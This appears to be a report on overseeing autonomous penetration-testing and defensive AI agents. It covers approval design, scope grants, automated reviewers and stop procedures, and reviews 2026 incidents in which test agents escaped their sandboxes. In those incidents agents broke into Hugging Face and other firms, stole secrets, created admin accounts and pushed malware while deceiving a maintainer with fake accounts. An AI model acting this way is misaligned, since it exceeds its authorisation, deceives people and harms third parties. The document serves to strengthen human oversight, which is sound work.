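A system can also slow the supervisor down, for example by keeping the "allow" button inactive for ten seconds. Mitchell and colleagues suggest more demanding steps for high-stakes moments, such as asking the supervisor what assumption the approval rests on. They mention early evidence that people may dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI.

A minimum wait affects only people who would have answered sooner. That could be many people, since Yan's participants averaged 8 seconds when they had to decide on every action. But they could spend the wait looking at something else, and they can't learn where a password came from just by waiting. Because delays add up, ten more seconds on each of 75 requests an hour would also raise the average time to an answer from about two minutes to seven. It makes more sense to keep forced delays for the few actions that nobody can undo.

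### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have measured the effects of briefly pausing fast trading. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. One fund manager's algorithm had sold about 35,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index in 13 minutes, and buyers had almost disappeared. An automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds.

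Selling pressure eased after the pause and prices began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, said the pause gave traders a chance to enter, change and cancel orders. But FIA, a futures industry trade association, reported that far fewer orders were waiting in the market after the pause than before it. The fund manager's algorithm also kept selling for several more minutes. The pause lasted only five seconds, which is hardly enough for a person to understand a crash, so much of the response probably came from other programs.

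Pauses on the Tokyo Stock Exchange last longer, typically three minutes. Traders can still place orders, but the exchange doesn't carry them out. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) studied about 500 of the largest listed companies from 2014 to 2021. Big news causes both pauses and volatility, so simply comparing paused stocks with others would be misleading. The study instead relied on Tokyo's limits being set in yen, which means the same percentage change can pause one stock but not another with a slightly different price.

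A trading pause at the start of the day, when most pauses happen, cut volatility over the next half hour by an estimated 31%. Traders used the time to place orders against the price movement, which reversed about 14% of it before trading began. The benefits were weaker for very volatile stocks that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling.

Evidence from other markets is mixed. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses on the US exchange Nasdaq helped traders work out a fair price while trading was stopped but made prices more volatile afterwards. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) found that volatility fell after halts in the European Union, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the four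 15-minute halts across all US exchanges in March 2020 raised volatility just after trading resumed, but also increased trading, including purchases of the worst-hit stocks. *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* (Brugler, Linton and colleagues, 2018) found that halting one stock in London calmed others that were still trading.

Hautsch and Horvath also found that traders behave differently when they expect a pause. A hacking agent might learn which commands trigger a pause and use others instead, so a testing firm should occasionally check actions that fall just below the threshold for a pause.

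The comparison between trading halts and pausing hacking agents is limited. An exchange can trigger a halt based on one number, the price, but no such number can be used to detect that an agent has entered a supplier's machine. A halt also stops everyone from trading, while pausing a defender's agent gives the attacker more time. Exchanges can cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, but an intruder who has stolen a password will still know it.

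During a trading halt, many traders with money at stake reconsider the price, but an agent's request for approval may reach only one person, who is busy with something else. Nasdaq's pauses for single stocks end after five minutes, even if no one knows what went wrong. That may be acceptable in a market where many people have a reason to act quickly, but a pause before an agent wipes a server should last until someone answers.

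## What is authorised in advance and by whom

The supervisor of the forty agents can keep up with about 75 requests an hour, so decisions made before the test have to govern the other 14,325 actions. Suppose the client says before the test that the agents must stay off the payroll system. An engineer puts the payroll server's address on a blocklist, and software checks every connection against the list before letting it through, so the client's one instruction applies to all of them at any hour.

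Limits set in advance work only if software can recognise them. Software can check an address more easily than an instruction such as "don't disrupt the business", and nobody can list machines that the agents haven't discovered yet. Many organisations haven't written down even the easy limits. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which 41% of organisations reported using generative AI for security work under a strict policy and 39% reported informal use with no policy.

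### The parts of a grant

A grant records what an agent may do and who allowed it. For the forty agents, it might look like this:

| Part | What the grant specifies | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The client's servers and office computers, by address; never payroll or a supplier's machine | A network filter |
| Methods | Scanning, password testing and known flaws; no attempts to crash a machine | A list of permitted tools and settings |
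| Data | Agents may show that they can open a customer table, but may not copy it | Accounts with limited rights; a cap on outgoing data |
| Time | 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. in the client's time zone, for two weeks | A filter that closes outside those hours |
| Rate and spending | Ten requests a second to any server, from all agents together; $3,000 of model use | A shared gateway; a billing cap |
| Approver | The test lead or a named deputy, and the client's operations manager for live systems | An approval system that accepts only their accounts |
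| Expiry | The last night of the test, or any change of AI model | Access keys that stop working |

Most of these parts have a counterpart in the *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, an early version of which was published in 2026 by OWASP, a software security foundation. Its requirements cover address ranges, lists of forbidden systems, passwords and who may approve what. One deals with time zones, because agents meant to work during the client's night could otherwise start during its working day. According to the project's overview, *APTS*, the standard has 173 requirements and firms can assess their own compliance.

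A rate limit has to apply to the agents' combined traffic. If each of the forty keeps to ten requests a second, together they can still send 400 a second to the same server. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, an implementation guide for the standard, suggests separate limits for each machine, each part of the network and the whole test. Its starting values for one machine range from 100 requests a second for low-impact actions down to ten for the most dangerous.

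The guide also describes a budget for accumulated risk. Each action gets a score b, which shrinks over the following t hours to

b × e^(−λt)

and the agents have to stop when the total passes a threshold. With the recommended λ of 0.1, a score halves in about seven hours. If the agents add five points an hour, the total levels off at about 50. A threshold of 40 would therefore stop them after 16 hours, while a threshold of 60 would never stop them, however long they went on.

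The guide also recommends resetting the total to zero after four hours without new risk, although the formula alone would leave 67%. Agents that sat idle for four hours would then get a full budget again, even though the client's network had become no safer. Elsewhere the guide suggests halving an action's weight after five minutes. It gives no evidence that any of these numbers predicts damage, so a firm would have to choose its own and watch how they work.

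The named approver must have the authority to approve the action. Neither the testing firm nor its client can authorise a break-in at a supplier, because neither owns the supplier's machines. Zeltser similarly says that one agent may not use another to do something it isn't allowed to do itself. If only one of the forty agents may test the ordering server, the other 39 must not be able to send commands to the server through that agent. Zeltser also ties responsibility to a role as well as a name, so that it passes to the next person in the job.

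When a grant expires under Zeltser's scheme, the agent has to ask before every action it used to take alone, including reading data. This is meant to make someone renew or withdraw the grant. Forty agents would produce 14,400 prompts an hour, so it would be more sensible to end the test. A defender's grant is riskier to let lapse, because it might run out during an attack. It should expire on a weekday morning, with a warning well in advance.

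Zeltser thinks a change of model should also prompt a review of the agent's authorisation, because the agent earned its autonomy with the old model. For hacking agents, a limit that was adequate for one model may also be too loose for the next, because the average success rate on Irregular's scenario tests more than doubled between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

### Written limits and enforced limits

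Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox without confirmation, and continued when told to stop. The instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing between the agent and the mailbox checked whether anyone had confirmed.

An enforced limit works even if the model ignores it. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* calls such limits structural controls and gives the example of a network policy that lets traffic reach only the addresses in scope. OWASP requires the list of permitted actions to be kept outside the model, where other software checks each command before running it. Its guide describes putting the list in the model's instructions and calling that "enforcement" as a common mistake.

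If a list of approved tools includes one that runs any command, the model in effect decides what is authorised. Hacking agents usually need such a tool, so a testing firm can't rely on limiting what its agents type and has to limit where their commands can go. The OWASP guide treats a list of permitted network destinations as the most important part of containing an agent.

Such a filter covers only the traffic that passes through it. Once an agent controls the client's file server, it can make that server connect to a supplier, and the connection never crosses the testing firm's network. The harness can look for the supplier's address in the command, but will miss it if a script computes the address when it runs. The client could block connections from its own network to suppliers, but this could interrupt real orders. Someone at the client therefore has to help enforce the scope as well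 as sign it.

Credentials can carry limits too. IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), a draft proposal for how agents log in to online services, would tie each access token to a particular task and purpose. This suits a defensive agent, which acts through accounts its owner gave it. It suits a penetration tester's agent less well, because that agent looks for other people's passwords, which come with whatever rights their owners had.

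Enforced limits can be wrong, as with the misconfigured router on AISI's hardest range, so someone should try to break them before the agents start. OWASP warns against trusting a barrier merely because the agent has never tried to cross it. Some limits are only instructions, such as telling the agent to look at no more customer data than necessary. Zeltser advises lowering any permission that neither software nor a manual check can enforce.

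### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

How much approval an action needs depends mostly on whether someone can undo it before the damage spreads and how far a mistake could reach. The table applies these two criteria to the forty agents and to defensive agents the same client might run.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach of a mistake | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly scanning office computers | Nothing lasting to undo | One computer | Free |
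| Logging in to a machine in scope with a password found in scope | Mostly | One account | Notice afterwards |
| Creating a test account on a client's server | Yes, if there is a record of it | One server | Notice afterwards |
| Scanning the servers that take orders | The outage, but not the lost orders | The whole business | One approval, from the client's operations manager |
| Logging in to a machine whose owner is unclear | No | Possibly another company | One approval, after the client identifies the owner |
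| Trying SQL injection on the live customer database | Not always | Every customer | Two approvals, from the test lead and the database administrator |
| Entering payroll or a supplier's machine | No | The client's staff or another company | Prohibited |
| Deleting live data to prove a weakness | No | The whole business | Prohibited |
| Defence: disconnecting one infected laptop | Yes, in minutes | One employee | Notice afterwards, up to five an hour |
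| Defence: disconnecting the ordering server | The disconnection, but not the lost orders | The whole business | One approval, from the on-call manager |
| Defence: wiping a server during an attack | No | The whole business | Two approvals, after disconnecting it |

Slow scans are free because they are numerous and a bad one does little harm. The word "slow" has to be an enforced rate.

A login can't be fully undone, because nobody can make an agent unsee what it read, but the client has already agreed to let the agents see that machine. A test account is easy to remove as long as somebody knows it exists. In both cases, a notice afterwards gives the supervisor a chance to end the session or delete the account. But if 3% of the agents' actions produced a notice, the supervisor would get 432 an hour, too many to read. The notices need to be grouped, perhaps into one line for each newly entered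 machine, or the agents will in practice be acting freely.

For the ordering servers, one approval should cover a whole scan at a stated speed, during an hour when the client takes few orders. The operations manager knows when that is, but the tester probably doesn't. The client also has to establish who owns the machine whose ownership is unclear, because that is a question of fact rather than skill. If it belongs to a supplier, the client has to refuse permission to test it.

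SQL injection on a live database should have two approvals, one from the test lead, who can tell whether the command is likely to change data, and one from the administrator, who knows whether the backup works. If each would catch 60% of bad requests and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch 84%. A second tester looking at the same screen would add less than the administrator, because the two testers would tend to miss the same things.

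OWASP's guide requires more senior approval as the impact of an action rises. Low-impact actions run automatically, medium-impact ones need standard approval within a suggested 15 minutes, high-impact ones need elevated approval within 30, and critical ones need senior approval plus live confirmation from an operator. A senior approver has the power to refuse an action but may know less about the affected system than the person who runs it.

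The agent is prohibited from entering payroll or a supplier's machine, and it cannot request approval to do so. The client has ruled out payroll, and nobody involved can give permission for the supplier's machine. An approval prompt would only let someone click "allow" by mistake. Deleting live data is dangerous and also pointless, because the agent can show that it has delete access without deleting anything.

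When defenders wait for approval, intruders have more time to steal data. Palo Alto Networks sells tools for containing intruders, and its *Precision Privilege Containment in the Era of High-Velocity Adversaries* cites intrusions that reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier. At that speed, a 15-minute wait would use up about a fifth of the time available.

The earlier inequality shows why the agent can disconnect a laptop without asking first. Suppose a fifth of the alerts are false, a supervisor would catch 80% of the false ones, and a wrongly disconnected laptop costs $200 in lost work. Review then saves $32 per alert on average. If it takes two minutes, it is worthwhile only when an intruder does less than $16 of damage a minute. For an ordering server whose disconnection costs $50,000, the threshold is $4,000 a minute, so it usually makes sense to ask. The earlier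 limit of five laptops an hour still applies, in case an intruder tricks the agent.

Once a server is disconnected, two people have time to decide whether to wipe it. One of them should know whether investigators still need the data on its disk.

The same command can belong in different rows, depending on what it acts on. Prophet Security's *Automated Remediation in the SOC* points out that ending a login session sounds minor but causes an outage if the session belongs to an automated account that feeds a live system. A table like this therefore depends on an accurate list of what each machine and account is for.

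### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix in August 2026 to help security leaders record such decisions. Each row covers one workflow, such as isolating infected machines, and lists how freely the agent may act, who is accountable, where a person can approve or reverse an action, what risk remains, and what would reopen the decision.

Zeltser defines five levels of autonomy, adapted from those for self-driving cars. At the Manual level, a person does everything. At Advisory, the AI only recommends actions, and at Supervised, it acts after a person approves. At Conditional, it acts alone within set limits and leaves exceptions to a person. At Independent, it acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. In a short version for SANS, Zeltser calls the move from Supervised to Conditional, where the supervisor no longer approves each action, the biggest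 jump in authority.

The level is set for each kind of action, not for the whole agent. Zeltser uses five kinds: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* had already proposed separating what an agent can do to data from how independently it acts. To distinguish writes from deletions, Zeltser classes an action as a write if the agent can undo every change in the same system, using the authority it already has, and as a deletion otherwise. Restoring from a backup doesn't count, because the backup might fail when it is needed.

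Disconnecting a laptop is therefore a write, and killing a suspicious program is a deletion. Prophet Security describes killing one process on one laptop as recoverable in seconds. Both descriptions are fair. The employee can restart the program, but killing it erases the contents of its memory, which may be the investigators' only evidence. An organisation that wants to automate this step could have the agent save the memory first.

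The table above lets a defensive agent disconnect laptops without approval from the start. Zeltser's sample row is stricter. The agent starts at the Supervised level, where an analyst approves each isolation. Accurate isolations over a full quarter are grounds for letting it act without approval on high-confidence alerts, for at most five workstations per incident. Two false isolations in a quarter are grounds for keeping the agent at Supervised or returning it to that level.

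Giving agents more autonomy only after they perform well is sensible where delay is acceptable, but a quarter without mistakes may be weak evidence. An agent that isolated 30 laptops without a mistake could still have a true error rate of almost 10%. At a busy centre, an agent with an error rate of 1% would be expected to make three mistakes in 300 isolations, so a rule that counts mistakes would reduce its autonomy even though it is probably the better agent. Changes in autonomy should depend on the error rate, measured over a minimum number of cases.

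The matrix fits penetration testing less well. Zeltser wants a person to inspect and approve each run of code whose behaviour nobody can predict. When an agent reads untrusted material that might contain planted instructions, actions with serious or irreversible consequences should also need approval or much tighter limits. Hacking agents routinely run unpredictable code and read other people's files, so under the approval rule a supervisor would have to review most exploitation. Their oversight therefore has to rely mainly on the tighter limits.

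The values in the matrix's sample rows are invented, and nobody has published a test of whether teams that use it have fewer accidents. Zeltser also warns that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. Some have preset modes instead, such as D3 Security's security operations agent. In one mode, an analyst approves every action that changes something. In another, the analyst approves a response plan and the software carries it out, with extra checks on high-risk commands.

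### What happened when people wrote the rules

All of this assumes that people can make good decisions before the run. In Yan's experiment with 18 everyday actions, a third group, made up of 35 of the 113 participants, first wrote standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

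The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, compared with 60% for those who decided on every action. The difference was 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Most of the rules left the decision to a person at a prompt. Of the 140, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered.

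People who had written rules allowed 67% of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts, compared with 40% among people who had written none. Some difference is to be expected, because people who chose "never" no longer saw those prompts, which left the more permissive ones to answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreaching actions in the group with rules still went ahead, counting those with and without a prompt. People may have felt that writing rules had already dealt with the danger, though the experiment can't show this.

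Private information was the clearest missed opportunity. Every request for it in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate ones. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask" and then approved 32 of the 46 prompts they received. They didn't know in advance what the agent would request, so "ask" must have looked like the careful answer.

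Yan recruited 19 of the 35 people later, for this group alone, which weakens the random assignment. Among the people recruited before that, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points. The rules also did not clearly save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them. People in all three groups felt equally in control, so a supervisor's satisfaction with a set of rules is little evidence that the rules work.

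It is unclear how much of this applies to trained staff, because the participants didn't work in software, spent about 11 minutes on the study and had nothing real at stake. Penetration testers know roughly what their agents will try and start from a contract that already contains firm prohibitions, so they would probably write fewer "ask" rules and make them more specific. The experiment gives no reason to expect them to approve two-thirds of out-of-scope requests.

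Experienced users may authorise too much in advance. Many of Claude Code's command-line users have written rules that let the agent run almost anything, so familiarity with agents doesn't guarantee careful authorisation. For professionals too, an "ask" rule probably only postpones a decision until the person making it is busier.

A testing firm can count how many of its rules decide whether an action is allowed, and how often each "ask" rule leads to a refusal. Yan suggests using repeated answers to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved many times. For hacking agents, someone should first check a sample of those approvals, because 200 approvals of a login in a row may mean that the login is safe or that the supervisor stopped reading the requests.

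### How an automated reviewer decides

Some platforms place an automated reviewer between fixed rules and prompts to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. Reading and searching files needs no review, nor does anything the user has narrowly allowed. Edits inside the project also go ahead without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to the reviewer, which would therefore handle nearly all of a hacking agent's actions.

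The reviewer is a language model. It judges what a command would do and whether the user authorised it, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script. A request to "clean up old branches" doesn't count as permission to delete a batch of them from a shared server. More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing other people's review.

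The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. The agent therefore can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach it. But the reviewer also can't tell where the agent got a piece of information. In the supplier example, it could see that the agent opened a file on one machine and later logged in to another, but not that the file contained the password. To trace the password to the file, it would need something like the recorder that Hossain and colleagues built.

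Each command first gets a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. A slower check, in which the model reasons before deciding, then reviews whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also released some dangerous actions. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the two checks together missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

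The reviewer is designed never to approve certain actions. Anthropic's list includes sending code or secrets to an outside party, and organisations can add others. A user who wants such an action has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run. At a false-block rate of 0.4% and 360 actions an hour, a harmless agent would reach twenty blocks in about 14 hours, so about three of the forty agents would return to manual approval each hour. Each could then produce 360 prompts an hour, nearly five times the 75 a supervisor can handle. A firm with a fleet of agents would do better to pause each agent that reaches a limit until someone has looked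 at why it was blocked.

The reviewer has improved since Anthropic first described it. After a two-week exercise in which the safety company Apollo Research inserted attacks into coding sessions, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude through planted instructions succeeded with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so this is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect. The same test provides better evidence about OpenAI's equivalent, which cut successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%.

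None of these rates would apply directly to penetration testing, because Anthropic's default rules block agents from searching for usable passwords, which is much of a tester's job. The firm would have to rewrite the rules to fit its scope and measure the error rates again.

### Whether automated review is still human oversight

One view is that automated review still counts as human oversight, because people choose the rules, can change them and still receive the difficult cases. Similarly, a surgeon's standing instructions to the night staff remain the surgeon's decisions while the surgeon sleeps. The practical case is even stronger, because at more than 14,000 actions an hour the alternative to automated review is no review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer also caught far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did.

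The opposing view is that a person who never sees an action isn't overseeing it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and that human operators may then struggle to understand the oversight or check that it works. Users of Claude Code can adjust the rules, but Anthropic wrote the defaults and the template that sets how the reviewer interprets permission. A supervisor who accepts both has delegated decisions about what to allow, as well as the work of checking each action.

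The automated reviewer's mistakes support this objection. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but read too much into something the user had said. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history, although nobody had approved that.

Whether the oversight is human therefore depends on the action. When software blocks access to the payroll server because the client ruled it out, it carries out a person's decision, and a different decision would have changed the outcome. No person exercises control when a model decides that a vague sentence covers a destructive command, although the control may still be a good one. A person should still approve the actions that the table marks as requiring approval, even if the reviewer is confident and regardless of what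 the law requires.

The supervisor also needs to see some of the actions the reviewer allowed, because any the reviewer wrongly allowed won't be among those it blocked. At about 33 seconds each, checking 20 allowed actions an hour would take 11 minutes. If one in a thousand allowed actions were out of scope, a random sample of that size would include one about every 50 hours, so most of the checks should be on actions involving new machines or newly found passwords.

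## Noticing and stopping an agent that has left its task

Spot checks of actions an automated reviewer has allowed will sometimes reveal an agent already somewhere it shouldn't be. It may have been there for a minute or a week, and the damage depends partly on how quickly people can stop it.

### Four delays

The time an agent has outside its scope can be divided into four delays. Noticing lasts from the agent's first out-of-scope action until somebody sees a sign of it. Understanding lasts until that person knows roughly what the agent is doing and where. Deciding lasts until someone with the authority orders a stop, and halting lasts until the agent's last action. If the agents take r actions an hour, the number they take in the meantime is

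actions = r × (noticing + understanding + deciding + halting)

For the forty agents in the penetration test, r is 14,400 actions per hour. If only one agent has left its scope and the total delay is one hour, the supervisor has to find that agent's 360 actions among 14,040 others.

Suppose the hour consists of 40 minutes of noticing, 12 of understanding, 5 of deciding and 3 of halting. An instant stop button would prevent 720 actions, while monitoring that raised the alarm in half the time would prevent 4,800. The formula counts actions rather than harm, and a single action can do most of the damage, but it shows which delay is worth shortening first. In three incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, that delay was usually noticing.

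### The AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to OpenAI, AISI counted those two as unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task didn't require them. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

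On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had started more than two days earlier, so the response took less than 2% of the time between the start of the activity and its containment.

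Detection took so long partly because nobody had built monitoring to watch the evaluation as it ran. AISI's general security tools raised the alarm after the fact. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports, citing AISI's technical paper, that no AI monitor was checking each action as it happened. AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so a connection to an outside website wasn't suspicious in itself. The agent's use of Tor was suspicious, but it used Tor only to get around some of the network restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. Without those restrictions, the alarm might have come even later.

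AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models. It acknowledges that it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable.

Someone outside AISI had probably already noticed the attack. Reuters (2026) identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for open-source projects to contribute to. He publicly warned that the proposed change contained malware. The agent denied this, and a second account it had created backed up the denial. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him second-guess himself. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot about it, and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

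Substantive oversight requires someone who both knows about the attack and can stop the agent. AISI could have stopped the agent at any time but didn't know about the attack. Demir recognised the attack, but he thought he was arguing with a person and couldn't stop the agent.

AISI concludes that several of the attempts nearly succeeded, and that "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier" stopped them. Demir's test of the code was itself a narrow escape, because the agent briefly had access to the test environment, according to a diagram from the technical paper described by Willison (2026). Demir also had only one suspicious change to examine, at his own pace, which is much easier than spotting it in a live log.

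The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse, and it hadn't told the agents to stay off other people's systems. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI has found no real-world harm from this behaviour, but can't yet say how likely it is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

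Willison finds the behaviour "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. Those conditions make this case a poor basis for estimating how often agents go astray, but they don't excuse the delay, since an organisation that expects trouble has more reason to watch for it. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) found that a third model, the newer GPT-6 Astra, also overstepped in simulations designed to test for this, for example by setting up fake accounts to get free computing power.

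### OpenAI's missed chances

OpenAI had several warnings before its own incident. It was testing agents in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The test, ExploitGym, is a set of tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws. Starting on 8 July, agents got out through a flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their tasks.

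In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the package service to exchange messages with other agents, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They partly understood the problem, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had brought the service down, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

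Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort important security signals from routine ones, according to SecurityBrief UK. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, while it was investigating a separate alert from 19 July.

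That alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had reached the internet. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. They also completed one of their assigned tasks, three minutes before the responders stepped in. At the pace of the forty agents, a delay that long would allow about 80,000 actions.

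The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much slower than the forty agents. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of their actions, spread over four and a half days, an average of 163 an hour. The forty agents would take 17,600 actions in 73 minutes. If reading an action takes 33 seconds, two people at a time could have read every recovered action as it happened, although they would have fallen behind during bursts. Machine speed alone therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice.

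OpenAI says its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on internal coding. It estimates in hindsight that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That alert might not have been enough, because the right people received the 27 June alert and let the run continue.

### Anthropic's search through old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 runs and began on 23 July. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, and they broke into the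 real systems of three organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

| | Who noticed, and how | Time to notice | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Its own security monitoring, from unusual traffic | More than two days | Within an hour |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face noticed the break-in; OpenAI's monitoring tool later flagged other activity by its agents | Eleven days from the agents' reaching the internet to the 19 July alert | Over five and a half hours to begin |
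| Anthropic | Its own staff, by reviewing old records | About three months for the earliest incident | The same day for all current tests |

The incidents at Anthropic involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find rare departures from scope unless something narrows the search, such as a list of runs that contacted an outside address.

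In one incident, an Anthropic research model stopped by itself when it found evidence that its target was real, but by then it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into a company's application. An older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that it had reached a real company but carried on. Anthropic is somewhat optimistic about the newer model's behaviour, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A supervisor can't rely on an agent to stop itself, or to do so in time.

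### Catching up on what the agents have done

AISI's evaluation team could understand its alert quickly because it knew the test and soon found something plainly malicious. Understanding an entire intrusion takes much longer. At 33 seconds each, one person would need about 160 hours, or four working weeks, to read the 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the events instead, but *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reports that the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked some of the responders' analysis.

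A supervisor returning from a break has a smaller version of the same problem. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes before a shift, which is only a rough guide to how long catching up takes. They may have needed more or less time than that, and a chemical plant changes more slowly than a network under attack. A responder who gets an alert at home probably understands the situation less well at the start than those operators did, and Endsley and Kiris found that poorer understanding slows decisions.

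The forty agents also keep working while the supervisor catches up. After a half-hour lunch, the supervisor has 7,200 actions to review. If the review takes 20 minutes, the agents will have added 4,800 more. The supervisor's picture of the network will be out of date by the time it is complete, unless the agents stop during the review.

This is the best argument for pausing an agent before anyone fully understands what it is doing. The agent then takes no further actions while people work that out, however long it takes. OpenAI has adopted a weaker version of this rule. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alerted teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody thought it had to stop.

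At the forty agents' pace, those two half-hours would still allow 14,400 actions. A testing firm can be stricter. If two false alarms a night each paused one agent for 20 minutes, the firm would lose 40 minutes out of 400 agent-hours. Pausing all forty agents each time would take up about 7% of a ten-hour night. Pausing them all may still be worthwhile if the agents share what they find, as OpenAI's did, because the others could otherwise use a password that the paused agent had stolen. A defender can't pause its agents so freely while an intruder is active.

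### What a stop has to cover

Ending an agent's run stops its next action, but things the agent set up earlier can keep working. The incidents at AISI and OpenAI provide examples of most of them:

| What remains | Example from July 2026 | What the stop should include |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | OpenAI's responders shut down six workloads that its agents had started | Every program the agent launched, as well as the agent |
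| Credentials | Agents at OpenAI used a stolen signing key to issue themselves new administrator credentials | Replacing the key as well as cancelling the credentials |
| Copies | OpenAI reported the model family shut down by 23 July, then found another version running and stopped it on 29 July | A list of every running version, and a block on new launches |
| Scheduled or repeating jobs | A script on Hugging Face's machines checked for new commands every five seconds | Removing the job and cutting off its source of commands |
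| Accounts | OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Accounts on every system the agent reached, including other organisations' |
| Files | An agent in AISI's test left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents followed | Notes, programs and stolen data, after saving copies as evidence |

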